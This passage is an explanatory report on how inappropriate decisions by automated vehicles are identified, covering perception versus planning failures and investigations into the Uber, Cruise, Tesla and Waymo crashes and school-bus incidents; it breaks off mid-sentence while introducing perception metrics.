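# Detecting inappropriate decisions by autonomous vehicles: perception failures, ethical choices and the evidence of acceptable driving

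## How an automated vehicle decides, and what makes a decision inappropriate

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, the largest American operator, reports more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many times a second, the software decides how fast to go, when to yield and how much room to give a cyclist. Most of these decisions are routine and appropriate. It is difficult to find the inappropriate ones, preferably before anyone gets hurt, and to work out what was wrong with them.

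The same manoeuvre can be bad for different reasons. A car that passes a school too fast may have failed to detect the school, detected it but not slowed down, or kept to a speed limit that was too high for the conditions that morning. An engineer would need different evidence to identify each of these problems and would fix each one differently.

### Who is driving

In most cars on sale, a human still makes the driving decisions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation, with no limit on where it works). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system helps with steering, braking or both while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system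 (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while engaged. When something goes wrong, a Level 3 system may prompt a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime, whereas a Level 4 system has to handle the problem without human help.

The levels describe the role a system's designers gave it, regardless of how well it drives. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control handles the speed is still the driver. By the same logic, driving superbly doesn't make a Level 2 system more than driver assistance, and a Level 4 system is still an ADS even if it drives badly.

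Nobody has yet built an ADS for every road. Each one has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Conditions can fall outside the domain during a trip, for example when rain starts or lane markings fade. SAE leaves it to the ADS to determine when such a change calls for a fallback, and the ADS can get that decision wrong.

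When a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it should enter a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition. Depending on what has failed, the vehicle may stop on the shoulder or in its current lane, and stopping in a live lane creates a risk for traffic approaching from behind.

A driverless vehicle can also receive remote assistance, which is information or advice from a human elsewhere who does not drive it. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to run over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The ADS still does all the steering and braking, but it now acts on the assistant's advice. If the bag turns out not to be empty, the mistake began with the assistant.

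### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling down a two-lane street at half past eight on a school morning. Parents have stopped their cars in a line beside its lane to drop off their children. The taxi has to decide how fast to pass the cars and how much room to leave them.

In the classical design, an automated vehicle decides what to do through a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control, and notes that separating them makes faults easier to trace and parts easier to replace.

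Waymo's vehicles first sense their surroundings with three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives the three-dimensional shape of the stopped cars. Cameras read the school sign and the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and works in rain and fog that would block a camera's view. A detailed stored map adds what the company already knows about the street.

Perception turns this stream of data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, such as five stationary cars and one adult walking on the pavement. The list and the road layout make up the world model, which is the vehicle's picture of its surroundings. Prediction then forecasts the next several seconds. The adult will probably keep walking, and the car at the front may pull out. The planner uses the world model and the forecast to choose a manoeuvre and a path, say 15 mph with a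 metre and a half of clearance, and the control software converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Each stage depends on the ones before it, and the planner depends on them entirely. Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the planner has to treat the world model as true. It has no other source to check the model against. Even a faultless planner will drive into a child who is missing from the world model. The forecast for an object also depends on its label. If the software labels a crouching child as a litter bin, it will predict that the child stays still.

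A worse problem on the school street is that a child standing between two tall cars may be invisible to every sensor on the taxi. Every entry in the world model can then be correct while the model leaves out the person who matters most. Perception has not exactly failed, because no signal from the child reached the sensors. The planner can make up for the gap only if its designers built or trained it to tend to slow down beside spaces the sensors can't reach.

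### When one network does everything

Splitting the work into modules creates interfaces that Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call brittle in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Engineers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that are only weakly related to good driving, and the planner may work from a delayed or simplified version of the scene. For example, the entry "car, stationary" omits that the car's rear door has just opened by a hand's width.

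In response, engineers build end-to-end systems. They train a single learned system to turn sensor data into a path, or into steering itself, so that training adjusts every stage to improve the final driving. In the narrow sense of the term, the system takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. Guan and colleagues note that many recent end-to-end systems still form intermediate representations, such as an overhead view of the scene, but learn them to improve the plan.

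Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end networks. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all pursuing them, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), but a Waymo vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end versions could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Axios does not treat the matter as settled. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which engineers train the model as a whole but it still outputs objects, road elements and trajectories in a form other software can inspect. A separate layer on the vehicle then verifies each path the model generates.

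For anyone hunting for bad decisions, the practical difference is whether there is a list to look at afterwards.

### Three ways to choose badly

Suppose the taxi passes the line of cars at 25 mph with half a metre to spare. At least three things could have gone wrong.

An inappropriate decision could be the result of a perception failure, meaning the choice was reasonable but based on a false model of the world. For example, low sun might wash out the cameras, so that the software misses a child standing at an open car door. The planner would then treat the street as an ordinary one with some parked cars, where 25 mph is a sensible speed.

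It could be a planning failure, meaning a dangerous or unlawful choice based on a correct world model. For example, the world model may have included the child and a forecast that she would step into the road, but the planner kept the same speed. Or the map may have recorded the 15 mph limit, but the taxi drove at 25 mph.

The remaining possibility is unjustified risk, where a lawful choice based on a correct world model puts too much risk on someone. The taxi is right that the limit is 25 mph and that no child is in view. But over a hundred metres, driving at 25 mph instead of 15 saves the passenger about six seconds and puts any child behind the parked cars in more danger. Clearance also affects who bears the risk, because moving further out from the parked cars protects the child but brings the taxi closer to an oncoming cyclist. Engineers use the term "risk distribution" for how a manoeuvre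 divides the chance and severity of harm among the people it affects.

Speed limits don't resolve this, because they can change at a sign while the danger stays the same. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, in a 25-mph stretch about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

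### Why the categories run together

The case of the hidden child fits all three descriptions. The sensors could not detect her, the planner chose a speed that left no margin for hidden hazards, and that speed was legal. An investigator's choice of label will depend partly on what they think a planner should assume about blind spots.

Perception also involves choices about risk. Engineers must decide how confident the software has to be that a shape is a person before the vehicle brakes. If they set the threshold too low, the vehicle brakes for shadows, which Molloy and McDermid note can cause a collision from behind, and if they set it too high, the vehicle misses people. A missed pedestrian may therefore look like a perception failure but result from the engineers' earlier decision about who should carry which risk.

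A vehicle's behaviour on the road often doesn't show whether perception or planning failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the passing of stopped school buses. Investigators need the vehicle's internal records to establish whether the software misread a bus's flashing lights or registered them and drove on. A bystander's video cannot show this, although the behaviour looks like a planning failure because a school bus is large and its lights are hard to miss.

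With such records, researchers can distinguish some perception failures from planning failures. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end research planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions changed what it met next, and used simulated vehicles that stood in the way, approached head-on or came from the side. The planner's own detections had included the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's.

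That result is striking, but it depends on a lenient definition of detection. In the breakdown for DiffusionDrive, a vehicle counted as detected if the system detected it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A late detection, or one with the wrong speed, could therefore be classified as a planning failure. Sorting the failures this way was also possible only because both systems output detections. A network that goes straight from images to steering has no comparable output for an investigator to check.

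The planning part of these networks reads internal features, which are long strings of numbers, so a visible list of detections can include an object that had little influence on the plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for that kind of gap in learned driving policies. The researchers gave the policies information about the surrounding vehicles directly instead of camera images, which largely removed object detection as a factor. They then trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read from a network's internal activity where a neighbouring vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If a probe succeeds, the network has encoded the forecast in some form. In near-collisions, the signal about the dangerous vehicle tended to arrive too late, even in policies with good overall driving scores. When the researchers altered the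 internal activity to correct a mistaken forecast, the plan they decoded from the network often moved towards a safer path.

It is hard to say whether that counts as a false world model or a bad choice based on a true one, because the input was right but the forecast inside the network was wrong. Some of the planning failures that Seyam and colleagues counted may well be of this sort, and retraining a planner to react more strongly won't help much if the forecast reaches it late.

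### Dangerous with nothing broken

None of these failures requires a broken part. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, the safety engineer Simon Burton observes that software can cause serious hazards even when it runs exactly to its specification on hardware that has not failed. Burton's example is Volvo's 2017 tests in Australia. The Swedish designers had trained their system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and predict their paths, but it could not interpret the movements of kangaroos.

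The kangaroo was a triggering condition, a circumstance that leads a system to behave dangerously even though no part is broken. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines such conditions as features of a driving scenario that set off a reaction in the system, which may lead to a hazardous event. The danger arises when the condition exposes a weakness the system already had. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes weaknesses of performance from weaknesses of specification.

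Both kinds of weakness could occur on the school street. Glare that hides a child exposes a weakness of performance, because the designers intended the cameras to detect her and they couldn't. A weakness of specification is harder to spot. The designers might have programmed the planner to obey the limit and keep a fixed distance from parked cars, without considering how the risk near those cars changes at drop-off time. The planner would then work exactly as specified, and the triggering condition would be the quarter of an hour on weekday mornings when children are dropped off. The ISO standard reflects this distinction, with separate headings for planning algorithms and for sensors and actuators.

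A mechanic who inspects the taxi afterwards will find no part to replace. Every other vehicle with the same sensors and software has the same weakness, and will keep it until someone identifies the condition that exposes it.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A crash is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to be bad. The taxi that drives at 25 mph with half a metre to spare will avoid a crash on nearly every morning, because no child steps out. Similarly, in the school-bus cases, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, but few people would call the passings acceptable for that reason.

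Luck also played a part in the simulations. DiffusionDrive missed the other vehicle in 6.9% of the episodes that Seyam and colleagues ran, and about five out of six of those episodes ended without a collision. Counting only crashes would have overlooked most of the detection failures.

A vehicle can also crash after driving carefully. A car at 10 mph covers nearly 4.5 metres in a second, so if a child runs out two metres ahead, no braking system will stop the car in time. When Seyam and colleagues generated dangerous scenes for training, they discarded 15% of their simulated attacks because no path gave the vehicle a safe escape after a one-second reaction delay.

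Whether a collision was unavoidable depends on how far back the assessment goes. A vehicle may brake perfectly once a child is in the road, yet may have chosen the wrong speed several seconds earlier. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened NHTSA's inquiry into the Santa Monica collision, frames the question as whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the hour and the presence of children. That question covers the approach as well as the braking, and it would have been fair to ask even if the child had stopped at the kerb.

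Judging a single decision fairly means considering what the system had detected or could have detected, what else it could have done, and what might plausibly have happened next. This is harder than counting crashes and more open to dispute, because someone has to decide what was plausible. Outcomes are still informative over enough miles, because luck evens out and a fleet that keeps making dangerous choices should have more crashes than one that doesn't.

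### Which evidence answers which question

Crash investigators can reconstruct one event in detail and often work out where in the chain things went wrong, but they mostly see events that ended badly. Controlled tests of perception show whether a system detects a given object at a given distance and light level. With simulation and scenario tests, engineers can check what the planner does when it has accurate information, and can rerun the school street with the child in a different gap each time. Engineers can use formal safety rules to calculate whether a speed and distance leave room to stop under stated assumptions, and runtime monitors, components that check the system while it drives, can apply such rules on the road. Crash rates show whether a whole fleet does better or worse than human drivers would over comparable driving, but reveal very little about which decisions were bad.

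Ethical arguments directly address how much danger a child should bear to save a passenger six seconds, which measurements of this kind cannot settle. Surveys and experiments show what people will accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. To support the decision on whether a vehicle may go on the road at all, developers assemble a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators and courts apply their own legal tests.

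## What crash investigations have found

Two American federal agencies, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publish most of the explanations of why automated vehicles made bad decisions. The NTSB investigates selected accidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. NHTSA looks for safety defects, including those in software, and can press a manufacturer into a recall. Its inquiries usually begin with a preliminary evaluation and may lead to a more detailed engineering analysis. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

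Crash investigations involving Uber, Tesla and Waymo, and the reports that Cruise commissioned about itself, provide enough detail to reconstruct five cases fairly closely. The accounts of the Tesla and Waymo cases are still preliminary.

### Tempe: losing track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

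The table condenses the timeline that NTSB investigators built from the vehicle's recorded data, which Uber supplied.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
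| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path | Plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Steering around no longer possible; one-second pause begins |
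| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Pause ends; alert sounds; plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The SUV lost a little speed before the emergency only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The ADS forecast where an object would go by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. The changing labels did so much damage because the ADS discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. Objects labelled "other" had no goal either, so the ADS treated them as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but after each new label the software had no record that she had moved.

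Consistent classification as a pedestrian would have helped, but the design was also weak at predicting pedestrians' movements. The ADS assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it might forecast a crossing from a person's observed speed, provided that it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. In the ISO standard's terms, Uber's system had a weakness of specification as well as one of performance.

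The SUV was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact when 3.9 seconds remained. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how abruptly it could build up. Within both limits, stopping from 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres, so a correct forecast at that moment would have allowed the SUV to stop about 30 metres short of the point of impact.

By the time the ADS determined that the woman was fully in its path, it could not stop in time within those limits. For emergencies like this, Uber had designed a one-second pause called action suppression. The ADS held off braking while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took control. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the vehicle swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the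 pause, the ADS would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

The software could not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Tempe police calculated that the SUV could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. One second of braking at that rate reduces a vehicle's speed by about 20 mph, which can be enough to save a pedestrian's life.

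Uber was relying on the operator to cover these gaps. An inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down towards the centre console, where a personal phone lay, for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. The last of these glances began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, so some complacency was predictable.

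Uber had also removed a backup, the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but those results are far better than the actual impact at 39 mph.

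Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the recorded video suggested. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the collision, so the video alone makes the crash look close to unavoidable. Uber has since changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake even when it cannot prevent a crash.

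### San Francisco: moving off after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a law firm's report and a technical analysis, both commissioned by Cruise.

The woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise vehicle's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph and later fled. The impact sent her into the path of the Cruise vehicle, which struck her at 18.6 mph.

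Koopman accepts that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan but finds that the ADS made several poor decisions. While the woman was still in the Cruise vehicle's lane, the vehicle accelerated from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Then, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise vehicle hit the woman, the software forecast paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a crash between them. The software was not designed to infer a crash from those paths, and the vehicle's only precaution was to move slightly to the right in its lane.

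The software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. She entered the Cruise vehicle's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to the technical analysis, braking at that moment would have prevented this second impact. The automated driving system sent its braking command about half a second later, and the vehicle had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it reached her.

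The worst decision came after the vehicle stopped. The ADS wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It had relied on the objects it was tracking just before the collision, and the vehicle's own body was hiding much of the woman from the lidar. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the vehicle set off towards the side of the road to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

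A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The vehicle stopped because her body resisted its movement and made the wheels slip, which the software registered as a problem with the vehicle's own motion. Without the wheel slip, it might have driven up to 100 feet.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, but with a person under the car it is about the most harmful thing the vehicle could do. The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure, so this was another case of a system acting on a false world model. It also acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the vehicle should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again.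 The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the vehicle was already pulling over by then.

Cruise then made the fault harder for others to find by not volunteering information about the dragging to the authorities. The contractors seem to have known about it almost immediately, whereas the company's crisis team worked it out for itself early the next morning. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and it described the later suspension of Cruise's operations as self-inflicted. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

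The omission also changed which decision people were judging. The first clip the vehicle sent to its remote assistants lasted three seconds and covered only the collision. Anyone who saw only that clip would have seen a robotaxi brake for a woman whom someone else had knocked into its path.

### Tesla: recognising that the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver remains responsible. When FSD can't detect the road properly, safety depends on the driver finding out in time.

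Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, and glare, fog or airborne dust can hide the lane or the car ahead. Tesla's degradation detection software should recognise when poor visibility has impaired FSD and warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines the alleged defect as a failure of that software to detect the degraded state and give an appropriate warning. NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

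Detecting degradation is a difficult perception problem because the software has to infer from a poor image that something important may be missing. A foggy road with nothing on it can look much like a foggy road with a stopped lorry hidden 80 metres ahead. Setting the threshold for a warning involves the same trade-off as setting one for detecting pedestrians, except that too many false alarms may lead drivers to stop paying attention. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of missed detections and false alarms, and for details of any changes since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

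Timing matters as much as detection. NHTSA wants to know how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how soon after that it hands over control. A car at 60 mph covers about 80 metres in three seconds, and the driver still has to look up, understand the problem and brake.

Tesla may have made its "FSD Degraded" alert easier to miss in 2024, when it changed the colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the changes and whether anyone had tested their effect on drivers. It also asked about public statements, including a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Elon Musk claiming that it can operate in all conditions. A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over in fog.

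NHTSA also asked about a Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision alone, as the company's system has since 2021. The title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

Tesla has since updated the detection software, and estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if those cars had had it. Even if the estimate is right, the other six crashes would have been unaffected, and an earlier warning doesn't always prevent a collision.

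Nine may also be too low a count, since limits in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. Under the definition in NHTSA's letter, a crash counts only if FSD was engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and its end, and if the vehicle, a later assessment or a consumer's allegation indicates reduced visibility. But the alleged defect is that the software fails to detect reduced visibility. When that happens, the vehicle's own records may contain no sign of glare or fog, and the crash will look like any other unless somebody complains or examines the video.

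### Austin: passing stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. In October 2025, media reports prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry into whether Waymo's vehicles were obeying such laws, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the first incident, in which a Waymo vehicle came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

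Waymo explained a cause in its December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its vehicles to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a Waymo vehicle yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

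In these incidents, the vehicles had responded to the bus by stopping or starting to stop. They then acted on a bad prediction, and the planner ranked getting out of the way above staying put, which a bystander's video would not show. The feature for priority vehicles had not previously caused this behaviour, so engineers who tested it separately from the new prediction method could easily have missed the problem.

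Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, its engineers noticed more of these events and found the cause. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix.

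The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct the best-documented one, which took place at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An unoccupied Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop.

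The Waymo vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

The ADS had chosen the safe action while the situation was uncertain, but reversed that choice after a human agent gave it wrong information. The recall concerned a different failure, a bad prediction, and even a perfect fix for it would not have prevented this violation. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's error. The agent may have had a poor image, too little time or a misleading view of the bus, and each would call for a different remedy.

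Waymo's use of the answer deserves as much attention as the answer itself. A mistaken "yes" would have made an empty car wait briefly, whereas after the mistaken "no" it drove past a bus that was loading children. Because the second error is so much more serious, it seems reasonable to require more evidence before the vehicle moves than before it waits, such as a second person's agreement or confirmation that the stop arms have retracted. NHTSA had raised the general issue on 3 December, when it asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria allowed a vehicle to proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance during the incidents.

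Four human-driven passenger vehicles also passed the bus that morning before the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo vehicle past it. Education Week (2026) reported that security videos from other incidents also show human drivers passing buses alongside automated vehicles. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people commit this violation. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to how much danger automated vehicles add, but a child crossing in front of the bus relies on every driver to stop.

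By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's filing, most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

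Both statements could be true. The later incidents may have clustered between November and March, before further improvements took effect. A vehicle can also pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a review of the fleet's own recordings would be.

### Santa Monica: the speed before the child appeared

In the collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, by contrast, the vehicle seems to have reacted quickly once a child came into view. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into the next street at about 8:30 a.m. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one, went around its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle, travelling at 17 mph, braked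 but hit her with the right side of its front end. She reported minor injuries.

The vehicle stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. The contrast with Cruise is encouraging, but this situation was much easier to interpret because the child had got up and walked away.

Waymo defended its vehicle by saying that it had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while the company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the difference matters a great deal, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

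The objection to Waymo's defence is that the important choice was the approach speed, whereas the comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. A human in "the same situation" presumably approaches at the same 17 mph, so the model cannot show whether that speed was sensible. A careful driver might have seen a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time and expected a door to open.

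Rough arithmetic supports the objection. At a constant rate of braking, stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so the distance in which a vehicle slows from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough to stop it from just under 16 mph. If the child had appeared at the same distance ahead of a vehicle travelling at 15 mph, it would probably have stopped short of her. She had also run almost all the way across the vehicle's front when it hit her, so she might have got clear if it had arrived even slightly later.

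The speed limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before the crash site, a distance the vehicle would have covered in roughly two seconds. NHTSA plans to examine whether the vehicle kept to the posted limits and how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave in and around school zones at these times of day.

By the same arithmetic, a vehicle doing the legal 25 mph would have hit the child at 19 mph or more, even if it had started braking at the same point. The Waymo vehicle was already well below the limit, which counts somewhat in Waymo's favor. A rule that a vehicle must always be able to stop for a child who runs out from behind any parked car would bring it down to walking pace on many ordinary streets. The case for a lower speed here rests on the particular signs of danger NHTSA listed, which were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

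### From single cases to rates

Investigators in Tempe and San Francisco found faults that crash counts would not have revealed. According to the NTSB, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. An analyst might have worried about rear-end collisions from this record, but would have had no reason to suspect that the software discarded its record of a person's movements whenever it changed their label.

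Recalls can expose faults of this kind before anyone is hurt. The manufacturer holds the vehicle logs and has to describe the defect, as Waymo did for the school buses. It can also restrict the vehicles while it investigates. According to a recall report from NHTSA (2026), Waymo took its vehicles off freeways in 2026 while engineers looked for the root causes of a problem involving construction zones. The report says Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The weakness of such reports is that the company writes them about itself. The school-bus filing gave a clear and plausible cause, but the violations continued, and at least one had a different cause.

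These investigations don't show how often a fault occurs. Investigators take up a case because somebody was hurt or a camera happened to be running, and they never hear about the times the same software did the same thing unnoticed. Even the known school-bus violations have no agreed total. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations up to mid-November 2025, while the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by later that month. Bot Mutiny found eight citations from the district listed in NHTSA's new filing, which keeps the overall total confidential. These figures cover different periods and count different things, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

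Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that could be true even if violations had become much rarer per week, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before the query. The later incidents do show that the problem continued, which is reason enough to investigate the remedy.

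To calculate a failure rate, investigators need to know how many opportunities the vehicles had to fail. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and it asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Austin's 24 violations would represent a failure rate of about one in twenty if Waymo's vehicles had encountered 500 stopped buses there, but about one in two thousand if they had encountered 50,000.

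## Controlled tests of perception

In a controlled test, experimenters know how many chances a system had to fail, because they created all of them. They can send a mannequin across a test track 20 times, or show a detector 20,000 labelled pedestrians, and count the misses. These tests are less realistic than ordinary driving, because the tester chooses what the mannequin wears and the photographs don't come from the vehicle's own camera.

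### How researchers score perception

Perception software can miss an object or report one that isn't there. It can misclassify an object or get its position or speed wrong. It can also lose track of an object for a few frames, or restart tracking each time the object's label changes, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with labels that people have drawn by hand. In camera images, both are usually boxes. The standard measure of fit is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Under a common rule, the detector has found a pedestrian if this fraction is above one half, and the miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians it fails to find. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, set out a widely used family of summary scores,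 the CLEAR metrics. In these, detection accuracy is:

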